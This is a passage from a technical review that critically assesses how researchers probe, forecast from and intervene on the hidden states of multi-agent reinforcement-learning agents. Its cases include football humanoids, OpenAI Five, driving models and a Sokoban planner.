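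The simpler players of 2019 developed in a similar way. The influence of the ball's position peaked quickly. The other players' influence stayed flat until about 5 billion steps, then rose as the players spread out and stopped running straight at the ball. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, the teammate's influence grew faster than either opponent's. Liu and colleagues infer from this that players learn to make use of a teammate before they pay attention to opponents.

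The reward rule is another possible explanation for the humanoid result. Moving the teammate can change which of the two players is closest to the ball, and only the closest player is rewarded for running towards it. An agent trained only to maximize this reward would still have a reason to respond to its teammate's position. The 2019 players received their reward for running towards the ball wherever the teammate was, and their sensitivity to the teammate still rose. This makes it less likely that the reward rule explains the whole humanoid effect, though it may explain some of it.

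CPD is awkward to measure in an agent with memory. If researchers suddenly move a teammate across the pitch mid-match, the new observation contradicts what the agent's hidden state has retained, and its reaction may reflect that contradiction. In the 2019 study, the researchers avoided this by analysing an agent whose policy had no memory, so they could substitute ten alternative positions at every step of a match. The humanoid players all have LSTMs, so the researchers measured CPD only on the first time step of a game, with the LSTM in a random state.

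The comparison is then fair, but it covers only the opening instant, so it misses how a player might watch its teammate's run for two seconds and adjust its own. The random memory state may also never occur in play. One could instead replay the preceding few seconds with the teammate on a different but physically possible path, so that the hidden state and the observation agree, but generating that path would take more work.

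Some of the placements are also unnatural. Uniform random sampling puts a teammate in a far corner as often as in an equally large area near the ball, but players in a match spend much more time in some places than in others. The average may therefore understate a response that matters in common situations, or include erratic responses to scenes the agent rarely met in training. Measuring at the first time step reduces this problem somewhat, because games start from random positions anyway, though only in the central part of the pitch. The 2019 substitutions are more exposed to it because they were made mid-match.

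A single average also doesn't show how the agent responds. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related tool that does, the Agent Response Map. They place a virtual agent, invisible to the real ones, at points all over the scene and plot what the policy or value network outputs at each point. In one of their games, predators gain a point and prey lose one when they collide, and both receive a small penalty for effort. The prey's preferred turning differed on either side of the lines midway between neighbouring predators, and the prey gathered along those lines. CPD would have shown that the predators mattered, but not that the prey steered towards the gaps between them.

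The map is made by moving the agent itself, which changes its distance to everyone at once, so it can't show which neighbour caused a response. To separate the neighbours' effects, Mi and colleagues used SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the output, and then retrained agents with certain inputs removed. Retraining shows whether agents can learn the behaviour without an input, but not whether the original agent relied on it. A football version of the map could be made by keeping the agent still, moving only its teammate and recording the direction of the agent's next kick.

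### The passing probe task

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing for a useful response with a five-second game in which passing should be advantageous. This passing probe task is unrelated to the linear probes that read the hidden state. One player, the passer, starts deep in its own half with the ball nearby. Its teammate, the receiver, starts near the halfway line, on the left or right wing with equal probability. Two defenders, drawn from the evaluation agents, start near the centre.

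The score depends on the direction in which the passer first kicks the ball:

score = 1/2 + 1/2 · sign(v) · sign(r)

Here v is the ball's sideways velocity and r is the receiver's sideways position, both negative for left and positive for right. A forward kick scores 1 if it goes towards the receiver's side and 0 if it goes towards the other side. The episode scores 0.5 if a defender touches the ball first or the passer kicks it backwards. A player that always kicked to the right would average 0.5, because the receiver is on the right half the time. If the average is reliably above or below 0.5, then the receiver's position affects the kick.

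The score first fell below 50% and then rose to 60% by the end of training. A player that scores 40% responds to its teammate as much as one that scores 60%, but kicks the ball away from the teammate. Liu and colleagues suggest that players who had not yet learned to coordinate were trying not to obstruct each other. CPD would count this avoidance as influence, as it would passing.

They describe the final result as the passer kicking to the receiver's wing 60% of the time, but whether this is right depends on how many episodes score 0.5. If none do, the passer chooses the correct side in 60% of episodes. If half do, 70% of the remaining kicks go to the correct side. If four fifths do, every remaining kick must be correct. A score of 60% could come from a player with a slight preference for its teammate's side or from an accurate passer that seldom gets a clean forward kick. Reporting the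 three outcomes separately would distinguish these cases.

The score is also a loose measure of passing, because it depends only on whether the ball goes to the receiver's side. A long kick upfield that drifts slightly to the right scores 1 if the receiver is on the right, even if the receiver has no chance of reaching it. The 60% result supports a modest tendency to kick towards the teammate, but it doesn't show that players reliably find a free teammate.

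Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure in their 2019 study. They gave one player the ball, put two opponents in front of it and placed a teammate to the left or right. They tested two snapshots of the same agent, taken after 5 billion and 80 billion training steps, and counted completed passes and interceptions in the first five seconds over 100 episodes for each arrangement. The earlier snapshot completed 0 passes in one arrangement and 31 in the other, with 100 and 90 interceptions. The later one completed 76 and 56, with 24 and 27 interceptions.

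Liu and colleagues counted any two consecutive kicks by teammates as a pass. They recorded 31 passes for the early player, even though they observed that it always tried to dribble, regardless of where its teammate was. Some of those passes probably came from a teammate running onto a loose ball. The later counts are well above 31, and in the traces of play the agent chooses its direction according to where its teammate stands. This is stronger evidence of passing than the humanoids' 60%, although it comes from a single agent with a much simpler body to control.

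### Whether the value function favours a pass

A player could kick towards its teammate out of habit, without representing what the pass is worth, so Liu and colleagues looked for that value in the forecasts from the scoring channel of the player's value function. They varied the ball's initial velocity in the passing task so that it would reach either the forward left or the forward right part of the pitch within a second. The pass-value correlation is the correlation between the forecast and a variable that equals 1 when the ball travels towards the receiver's wing and 0 when it travels towards the other.

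At the end of training the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both passer and receiver. To see what this means, suppose that half of the velocities point each way. Then

r = (M₁ − M₀) / 2s

where M₁ is the average forecast when the ball travels towards the receiver, M₀ is the average when it travels away, and s is the standard deviation of all the forecasts. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. Squaring them shows that the choice of wing accounts for between 4% and 16% of the variation in the forecasts.

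These values are modest, but even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the chance of a goal should also depend on the ball's speed and exact direction. The sign of the correlation is more informative than its size, because it was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training, which shows that the layout of the task doesn't produce a positive value by itself.

The passer's result is more informative than the receiver's. A receiver with no notion of teamwork could learn that a ball travelling to its own wing is good, because the ball is coming towards it. But the receiver is equally likely to be on either wing, so the passer's forecasts can favour the correct one only if they depend on the teammate's position. This is fair evidence that the passer's value function represents, to a limited degree, that the ball is better near a teammate than far from one.

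Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents understand the benefit of kicking towards a teammate and can act accordingly. The data support each half of that claim, but they don't show that the understanding leads to the action, since the policy does not use the value function during a match. The probe score and the correlation both rose over training, but so did many other things. One could test the link by checking whether the passer kicks towards its teammate more often in episodes where it forecasts the greatest advantage from passing.

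These tests don't require the passer to represent what its teammate intends. The receiver's position is enough to choose the correct wing, and its velocity is enough to kick a little ahead of it. A test of whether the passer represents intention would have to keep the teammate's position and velocity the same and change what it is likely to do next. For example, the test could pair the passer with a teammate that habitually cuts inside and then with one that stays wide, and check whether the passer's kicks change after it has watched each for a while. The humanoids trained only with copies of themselves, so they may never have needed to learn to represent a teammate's intentions.

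### Memory, coupling and influence over time

Researchers can answer some questions about how teammates affect each other from recordings of ordinary play. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They studied 37 cooperative tasks from widely used benchmarks, including the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi, and SMAX, a set of battles modelled on StarCraft. They trained agents with and without memory, using two standard algorithms, and repeated each experiment ten times. Most of their measures are forms of mutual information.

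The first question was whether memory helps at all. Agents with recurrent networks earned significantly more reward than memoryless agents in 16 of the 37 tasks. Five of the other 21 tasks are layouts of the original Overcooked, where agents see the whole kitchen and have little reason to remember anything. Without those five, memory helped in half of the tasks. The test could also have missed small advantages because each condition had only ten runs, so memoryless agents weren't necessarily just as good in the tasks where memory showed no significant gain.

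Agents depended on their history much more often than they benefited from it. In all 37 tasks, an agent's history contained some information about its next action that its current observation did not. This matters when examining hidden states, because past information can affect a network's actions without improving its play.

Tessera and colleagues then separated two ways in which teammates' actions can be related. The first measure, action–action coupling, is

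AA = I( A_i ; A_j | O_i , O_j )

It asks how much agent i's action reveals about agent j's action at the same moment, given what both currently observe. The second, directed action information, concerns the past:

DAI = average over t of I( history of i before t ; A_j at t | history of j before t )

It measures how much agent i's history helps to predict agent j's next action for someone who already knows agent j's own history.

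Coupling can be high even when directed information is zero. Suppose two agents must use different doors and have settled on alternating, so that whenever one goes left the other goes right. If nothing in their observations reveals whose turn it is, one agent's action completely determines the other's, and the coupling is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely actions. But each agent's next move also follows from its own last move, so the partner's history adds no information and the directed information is zero. The agents are perfectly coordinated, but each would keep alternating even if its partner changed its habits.

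Now suppose agent 1 picks a door at random each time, and agent 2 observes the choice and copies it on the next step. Agent 2's current observation fully explains its action, so the coupling is zero. But agent 1's last choice predicts agent 2's action, which agent 2's own history cannot do, so the directed information is about 0.69.

Tessera and colleagues found coupling in 24 of the 37 tasks and directed information in 30, with ten tasks showing directed information but no coupling. The pattern varied a great deal between benchmarks:

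| Benchmark | Memory raises reward | Coupling at the same step | Partner's past predicts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX battles, original maps | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX battles, revised maps | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (simulated robots) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
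| Overcooked, revised | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The battles are probably the closest of these to Capture the Flag, and memory helped in all 12 of them. The original Overcooked seems more like the case of the agents with the doors, where the agents' fixed habits suit each other and what the partner did earlier often makes no difference.

One of the particle tasks gives some reason to trust the directed measure. In this task, an immobile speaker knows which landmark is the goal, and a mobile listener has to find out from the speaker's messages. The pair can succeed only if the speaker influences the listener, and this task had the highest directed information of the three that Tessera and colleagues examined in detail.

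The counts of 24 and 30 may still be too high. To decide whether a value was meaningful, the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recomputed the measure and checked whether the original value exceeded the average of the shuffled ones. A value produced by noise alone would pass this check about half the time. They also took the highest value across agents and training methods, which gives each task several chances to pass. They call this conservative, but it is conservative only in that it makes them less likely to conclude wrongly that a task lacks a property.

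Directed information can also arise without influence. If one player sees a flag fall a second before its teammate does, its history will predict the teammate's next move even if the teammate ignores the first player. Tessera and colleagues describe a value above the baseline as evidence of "genuine causal influence" in one passage, but later caution that their measures capture statistical dependence and not causation. The caution is right, and it would apply especially to the humanoid teams, whose two players share the same network and so tend to react alike to the same event. Establishing influence would require changing what one player does and checking whether its teammate's later actions change.

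### Shared activity in two networks

Another approach is to record the networks of two interacting agents at once and look for shared activity. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, first with pairs of mice and then with pairs of artificial agents. In the mice, they recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour.

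Their method looks for patterns of activity in one brain that rise and fall together with patterns in the other. If X and Y hold the activity of the two brains over time, it finds weights u and v, each of length one, that maximise

cov( Xu , Yv )

The best pair of weights gives the first shared dimension, and the method then finds further pairs at right angles to those already found. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions whose correlations were stronger than those in data with shuffled timing, and called them the shared subspace. The rest of the activity formed the unique subspace. About 30% of the variation in activity was shared in inhibitory neurons, compared with about 5% in excitatory neurons. When a divider separated the mice, they had no significant shared dimensions.

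Shared activity can arise without either animal representing the other, because two mice that run at the same time will have correlated activity in any neurons that respond to running. Zhang and colleagues therefore tracked the animals' movements and separated coordinated movements from uncoordinated ones. The partner's uncoordinated movements still accounted for about 20% of the shared activity that behaviour could explain. Since these movements did not match the animal's own, the neurons must have carried some information about the other mouse.

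The artificial agents were an explorer, which earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and a chaser, which tried to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each had its own recurrent network of 256 units and could see only part of the arena. As the chaser learned to follow the explorer, the two networks developed shared activity. Agents trained without the social rewards, for comparison, collided about as rarely as untrained ones.

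When Zhang and colleagues then disrupted the network components that contributed to the shared activity, the agents took substantially fewer social actions. This result adds to the correlations by showing that those components matter for the behaviour. As with the frozen units of the virtual rodent, the size of the effect is best judged by comparing it with the effect of disrupting a similar amount of other activity.

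It is less clear that the shared activity itself drives the interaction. A chaser needs some internal signal for where the explorer is, and that signal will correlate with the explorer's own activity because both depend on the explorer's movements. Disrupting the signal would stop the chase, as a blindfold would, even if nothing in the explorer's network matched it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the chaser uses information related to its partner, but weaker evidence that two networks need synchronised activity to interact.

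The same laboratory has since extended the comparison from chasing to cooperation. In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, senior author Weizhe Hong says that mice and artificial agents independently developed similar strategies and neural representations. Similar tasks may by themselves produce similar representations, so the parallel alone does not show that mice and artificial agents cooperate by the same mechanism.

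What agents observe can also determine how alike their networks are. In StarCraft II battles between teams of five, agents can be rewarded individually for the damage they do or share a team reward. When agents could observe their own unit type, a linear probe read the type from their networks about equally well under both rewards. When the type was hidden, the probe did much worse under both. Observation explained the difference between the networks, while the reward mainly affected how varied the agents' actions were.

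The same problem would arise in comparing the hidden states of two humanoid teammates. Because they have identical weights and observe the same ball, their activity would be similar even if neither took account of the other. A suitable baseline would compare two copies of the player in different matches, at moments when the ball and their own bodies were in similar positions. Any additional similarity between real teammates would then have to come from playing together.

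## Whether the hidden state predicts what comes next

Good team play seems to require some ability to anticipate the next second or two, since a pass to a running teammate's current position will usually miss. The passing tests did not measure this ability directly, but researchers can look for it with the linear probes they use for present facts. They pair the hidden state at one moment with the answer to a yes-or-no question at a later moment, and count how often the probe predicts that answer correctly.

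### Three explanations for a correct forecast

Suppose a probe uses a football player's hidden state to predict whether the ball will be within two metres of the opponents' goal one second later. The probe is right in 85% of the cases where the ball gets there and 85% of the cases where it doesn't. That accuracy is consistent with three different claims about the player.

One possible explanation for a probe's success at predicting an event is that the present state of the game already makes the outcome likely. For example, the ball may already be rolling towards the goal, so its position and velocity determine where it will be. The hidden state only has to contain that position and velocity. The probe makes the forecast, because it learns during fitting that a ball moving this way usually ends up near the goal.

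Another possibility is that the agent anticipates the outcome. For example, the network may have learned from earlier matches that a teammate who has the ball in a certain position tends to shoot. It would then compute something like the chance of a shot, which could help the agent run in for a rebound.

The third claim is that the agent has a plan. This would mean that while the agent itself has the ball, its network already represents the ball arriving at the goal, and the agent takes its next few steps because they lead to that outcome.

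The 85% accuracy can't distinguish between these claims, because it measures only whether the predictions come true. One test is to train a probe on the observations. If it also reaches 85%, the game's predictability is enough to explain the result. Another test is to have a different policy take over the player's body at the moment of the forecast. Forecasts that depend on the player's own future actions should then get worse, while those that depend on a rolling ball or a teammate's habits should stay about as accurate. Even that wouldn't show that the player has a plan, because the change of policy would also disrupt forecasts about a player that kicks at any ball in front of it.

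*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a stricter checklist for planning in agents that push boxes onto targets. The checklist requires the agent to represent consequences several steps ahead, in a form that a probe can recover well above a suitable baseline. It also covers whether the agent refines its plan as it computes and revises it when the route turns out to be blocked. Researchers have to intervene on the represented future to find out whether it guides behaviour.

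### Forecast accuracy and Elo in football

Liu and colleagues expected better football agents to be better forecasters, by analogy with findings about human athletes. They again fitted linear probes to the hidden state, but with labels from several horizons later in the match. For each agent, they averaged the accuracy over all the game features in their table, then fitted a straight line relating that average to Elo.

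They made this comparison twice. One comparison used five agents from their best population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1250. On the usual scale, the strongest of these should win about 93% of matches against the weakest. The other used the top three of 16 players from each of the four training schemes in the ablation study, halfway through training. Accuracy and Elo were positively correlated in both.

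The samples are very small. With five agents, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. With twelve, the threshold is about 0.58, but that assumes the twelve are independent. They may not be, because population-based training involves copying, so the top three players in a population may be closely related. Counting each training scheme as one case leaves four points and raises the threshold to about 0.95. Liu and colleagues describe both correlations as positive but do not give the coefficients in the text.

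They also summarise the result as an ability to predict what opponents and teammates will do. But the average covers every listed feature, and many of those concern the ball or the agent itself, so an agent could raise its average a good deal without getting any better at predicting other players.

 

As with the probes of present facts, each agent was tested on its own games, and stronger agents may produce more predictable play. A larger sample would not fix this. Early in training, for example, teammates crowd around the ball and the closest player changes constantly. Suppose the answer to "Is my team closest to the ball?" changes within a second 30% of the time in a weak team's matches and 10% of the time in a strong team's, equally often in both directions. A forecast that repeats the present answer would then be right 70% of the time for the weak team and 90% for the strong one, so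 accuracy would rise by 20 points with playing strength even if no agent anticipated anything.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Players trained only on goals could not get up after falling, so once such a player is down, it is easy to predict that it will still be on the ground a second later. Comparing agents on their own games could therefore exaggerate the relationship with Elo or hide part of it.

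### Probing every agent on the same games

Researchers could make this comparison fairer by replaying the evaluation agents' matches through each trained network, which would also help to check the probes of present facts. They would feed the same recorded player's observations into every network and fit the same probes for each, holding out whole matches for testing. The probes would then be predicting the same future events for every network, so more predictable play could no longer explain a difference in accuracy.

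The design also needs two baselines, one that predicts from the observations with access to the same history as the LSTM, and one that repeats the present answer. On shared games these baselines are the same for every agent, so they can't change the correlation between accuracy and Elo. Comparing against them would show whether even the best agent's hidden state makes the future easier to predict than the observations do. If accuracy rose with Elo on the agents' own games but not on the shared ones, the likely reason would be that stronger agents play more predictably.

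Shared recorded games would also help detect plans, because the recorded player does not carry out the plans of the network being tested. A network that represents its own next kick should predict kicks well in its own matches and noticeably worse in the recordings. Its predictions of an opponent's next kick should worsen less. The recordings would need to include both weak and strong play, since a weak agent's network might otherwise predict badly only because the situations are unfamiliar.

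Some recent work on language models uses controls of this kind. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's hidden state can be used to predict that the agent is about to need something from memory, and compares this with predictions from observable metadata and the surface text. The paper describes its claims as predictive, not causal. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), nonlinear probes predicted a small model's later hidden states but gave inconclusive results about planning.

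### Long horizons in OpenAI Five and a foraging agent

The best-known claim about decoded plans concerns OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Matches average about 40 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games when OpenAI opened it to the public in April 2019, counting abandoned games as wins. Five LSTMs each controlled one character. The training algorithm passed learning signals back through only 16 time steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, so it is not obvious how the system learned to pursue objectives that take minutes.

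Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to predict coming events from the LSTM's hidden state. The events included the player destroying a tower and the enemy team destroying an allied building. Working backwards from the end of a game, they set the label at each step t to

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so the label is about 0.78 when a tower will fall in 30 seconds, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90. Training used 34-second slices, and many events happened after a slice ended. In those cases, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaced the missing label, much as a value function is trained on its own later estimates.

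Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the decoder predicts, and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of predictions that come true. They plot both but give no values in the text. Scores for the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while scores for enemy objectives kept improving until the last, version 56,000. The researchers conclude from the timing of correct predictions that OpenAI Five plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

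That range comes from the earliest moment a decoder correctly predicted each event, which favours long horizons because a decoder that often crosses its threshold will sometimes do so early by luck. Showing how precision and recall decline as the event gets further in the future would be more informative.

The study also has no decoder trained on the observations. Towers in Dota 2 must be destroyed in a fixed order along each path, and a team that is ahead and gathering near a tower will often destroy it. A nonlinear decoder might predict this from current positions and strengths, so the results don't rule out that the game was predictable from the observations.

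Some of the decoded events, such as the enemy's attacks on a player's own buildings, cannot be that player's plans. The improvement in predicting enemy objectives must therefore come from anticipation or from a better record of the present. The researchers also decoded approaching deaths. In one match against the world champions, OG, the decoder predicted that a character would die, and the predicted chance of death fell as the character escaped. The same method produced the tower forecasts, so decoding an event well in advance does not show that the agent planned it.

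A better candidate appears in the second match against OG. The decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. 27 seconds later, the team had approached that tower, and the decoder also predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy arrived to defend the base tower, and the decoder no longer predicted a continued attack. This change could reflect a revised plan, but it could also come from a forecaster lowering its estimate when a defender arrived.

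Raiman and colleagues also replayed the first OG match through successive versions of a newly trained agent and compared the decoded chances of winning. The estimates from early versions were less confident, and those from later versions came closer to the pattern of the system that had played the match. This is a small-scale use of the shared-games design, so differences in play can't explain the change. But it covers only one match, and the later versions' estimates could agree with the final system's without being accurate.

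Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, use the term "planning horizon" for a similar measurement in a single agent. Their agent searched a large simulated arena for food and water while avoiding predators. A linear decoder could use the agent's hidden state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead more accurately than a baseline derived from the average distance agents moved.

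The agent had received extra training to report its current position relative to its starting point, and without that training the decoder did no better than chance. The decoder may therefore have inferred future positions from the agent's current position. The agent explored in loops and periodically returned to its start, so when it was far to the east, it would probably be further west 50 steps later. It had probably also been further west 50 steps earlier, and the decoder did recover positions equally far in the past, which planning cannot explain. A baseline that predicted future position from current position alone would test this explanation.

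### Drivers and the cars around them

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated driving, includes a comparison with raw inputs, which the football forecasts lack. It examines a driver trained by reinforcement learning, another trained to imitate recorded human drivers, and SMART, a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. Each driver has to deal with others whose next moves it can't observe, although traffic is not a team game.

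The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They subtracted the F1 score of a probe on the raw input from that of a probe on the network. The difference shows how much easier the network makes the forecast. For the reinforcement-learning driver, it changed as follows with the number of training scenes:

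| Training scenes | Vehicle collision rate | Other vehicles, 1 s ahead | Other vehicles, 4 s ahead | Own car, 1 s ahead | Own car, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.200 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.056 | −0.008 | 0.289 | 0.277 |

The driver with more training crashed less, but other vehicles' positions four seconds ahead were no longer easier to predict from its network than from the raw input. Its own future position became easier to predict from the network. Better performance therefore does not always come with better forecasts of others, although the football correlation might suggest otherwise.

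The gain could also have shrunk because the traffic changed. Jeon and colleagues found that even raw-input probes did better in the reinforcement-learning driver's traffic than in the imitator's, and suggest that drivers trained together behave more predictably. If the raw input predicts more of what happens next, the network has less to add. The same effect could have produced some of the correlation in football, where there was no raw-input baseline to check against.

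Jeon and colleagues then examined what the probes predicted just before collisions. For the imitating driver, the signal for nearby vehicles was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning driver showed a similar pattern, though in far fewer crashes. They conclude that the drivers represent the critical vehicle too late to avoid it. But examining only collisions leaves out the cases where a driver anticipated danger and braked in time. Comparing collisions with near misses would show whether early forecasts distinguish the drivers' successes from their failures.

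To link these errors to the driver's own planning, the researchers changed the network's representation of another vehicle. If g is that representation and w_s is the probe's weight vector for a chosen square at horizon s, the new representation is

g′ = g + α · (average of w_s over the horizons)

where α sets the strength of the change. A separate probe, further along in the network, then read out where the driver's own car was heading. In some scenes the researchers placed the other vehicle's predicted path across the car's own, to see whether the decoded plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

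| Model | Plan adapted to a new conflict | Plan recovered after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating driver | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement-learning driver | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The decoded plan changed as intended in roughly six cases out of ten. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that information about other vehicles feeds into the plan. However, the change was measured only with a probe, and the researchers did not count how many crashes the corrected networks avoided on the road. They show a few examples in which they inserted a random square instead, but give no success rate for that control. The perfect recovery rate for the reinforcement-learning driver is based on five scenes.

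It is also unclear whether the plan responded to a forecast. A car moving at 10 metres per second relative to the grid covers less than one square in a second, so its square one second ahead is often its present square or the next one. Adding the probe's weights for a future position may therefore also change where the network represents the car as being now, and a driver that only reacts to nearby cars would swerve too. To test whether the forecast itself matters, one could remove the part of the weight vector that encodes present position and repeat the intervention with what remains.

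## Whether the agent uses what can be read from it

Jeon et al. changed how a driving agent's network represented another car to test the agent's plan. Such experiments are rare for agents that play in teams. Jaderberg et al. and Liu et al. read their agents' hidden states but did not alter them, so their probes don't show which of the decodable facts the agents use.

### The argument from decodable to used

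It is tempting to close that gap by argument. Laid out step by step, the usual reasoning is:

1. A linear probe can predict some fact, say that the agent's teammate is unmarked, from the hidden state.
2. The fact is easier to predict from the hidden state than from the raw observations, so the network must have done some work to represent it.
3. The predictions get better as agents get stronger.
4. So the representation is part of what makes the agents play well.

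A probe can read information from an agent's hidden state that the agent doesn't use to choose its action. Imagine a player whose hidden state has only two activations, currently h = (2, 1). A probe for "my teammate is unmarked" uses the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Its score is h·d = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which clearly indicates that the teammate is unmarked. The player's preference for passing over dribbling is 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second, which equals 1. The logistic function converts this to a 73% chance of a pass. Because the weights (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles to d, moving the hidden state any distance along d changes the probe's score but not the chance of a pass.

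A network can easily represent facts that its policy ignores. Besides choosing actions, the FTW agent had to predict its return and, as an auxiliary task, its upcoming rewards. Whether a teammate holds the flag matters for both predictions, so the network could represent that fact for the predictions alone. A fact may therefore be easier to read from the network than from the raw observations even if the policy doesn't use it.

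Even if a fact becomes easier to read from an agent as its play improves, the policy may not use that fact. Longer training improves the policy, the value function and the auxiliary predictions together, so a fact that only the value function uses will also become easier to read.

Agents can also choose better moves in games where probes decode less from them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested agents built from language models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. They played repeated games against an opponent of one of two types, and had to infer the type from its past moves. In the hardest of three versions, probes decoded the opponent's type least accurately, sometimes barely above chance, yet the larger models chose the best reply more often than in the easiest version. The prompts gave different amounts of information in each version, which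 could have affected the comparison. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models acted directly on the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without first representing its type.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its activations. They removed linguistic properties, such as part of speech, from the activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The size of this drop did not correlate with how well a probe could read the property.

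### Removing, patching and steering

To see what an intervention adds, suppose another player has the same hidden state, (2, 1), and the same probe direction d, but its preference for passing is the first activation plus half the second, minus 1. Its preference is then 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of a pass.

One can remove the direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

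h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here h·d is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score is zero. The preference falls to −0.5 and the chance of a pass to 38%, so this player was using something that lies along d. The first player would still pass 73% of the time.

Removing the fact a probe reads can wrongly suggest either that the agent uses it or that it doesn't. If the probe's score normally varies between 1 and 3, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it has never been in, and a change in play may only reflect that disturbance. Setting the score to its average disturbs the network less. If play doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the fact along another direction, so researchers should fit a new probe after the removal to check that the fact is gone. Removing a random direction as well shows how much damage any removal does.

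Patching borrows a value from another run. Take two scenes that differ only in whether the teammate is marked, and record the hidden state in each. Copying the whole state from the unmarked scene into the marked one would carry over everything else in it too, including the player's own balance. A more specific patch copies only the part along d:

h′ = h_marked + ((h_unmarked − h_marked)·d)d

If the marked scene produces activity of (1, −0.5), the probe's score is 0.2 and the player passes 44% of the time. Raising the score to 2, its value in the unmarked scene, changes the activity to (2.08, 0.94), and the player then passes 82% of the time. This result is easier to trust because the inserted score occurred in play. Merel and colleagues used the cruder form of intervention when they overwrote a layer of the virtual rodent's network with activity from a spin.

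Steering, which Jeon and colleagues used on the driving networks, adds a chosen multiple of the direction d to h (h′ = h + αd) and needs no second run. In the marked scene, α = 1 raises the chance of a pass from 44% to 68%, and α = 2 raises it to 85%. A smooth rise like this is more convincing than one large jump, because a large enough α will disrupt any network.

The direction that best predicts a fact can differ from the direction in which the network's activity changes when the fact changes. Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed this out for brain imaging in 2014. Suppose one unit carries the fact plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the fact changes during play, only the first unit's activity changes. Steering along the probe's weights also changes the second unit's activity,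 which doesn't depend on the fact.

Sobotka and colleagues steered their language models by pushing the activations along the weights of probes for the opponent's strategy. They compared the resulting action probabilities with those the model gives when the opponent actually plays that strategy. Steering moved the model closer to this target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a card game based on poker, one of the models stayed at about chance. The weak effect could mean that the models make little use of what they represent about the opponent, or that the probe's weights are a poor direction for steering.

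A separate measurement avoids that ambiguity because it does not alter the activations. The researchers computed the best reply to the strategy the probe decoded and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best reply would have earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have secured 96.2% of the available improvement, which suggests that a network can contain nearly all the information needed to play well and still play poorly.

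The 95% figure probably overstates how often a model failed to use a belief it held, though. In half of two-by-two games with independent random payoffs, one action is better whichever move the opponent makes. A model that chooses the other action in such a game has failed to read the payoffs. The researchers' printed example prompt is one of these games, where action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A only 4.2 or 4.4. Counting only the games in which the best reply depends on the opponent would be a cleaner test.

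### A planner in Sokoban

The most complete case so far comes from a single agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies this agent, a recurrent network called DRC that learned the game from reward. DRC is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model of the world for simulating the effects of its actions. It still behaves as if it plans, and it does better with extra time to compute before it moves.

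The researchers first defined a plan inside the network as two facts about each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together, these facts form a map of intended routes. DRC's hidden state keeps the layout of the grid, with separate activations for each square, so small linear probes could read the map square by square. They read it better from the hidden state than from the raw observations.

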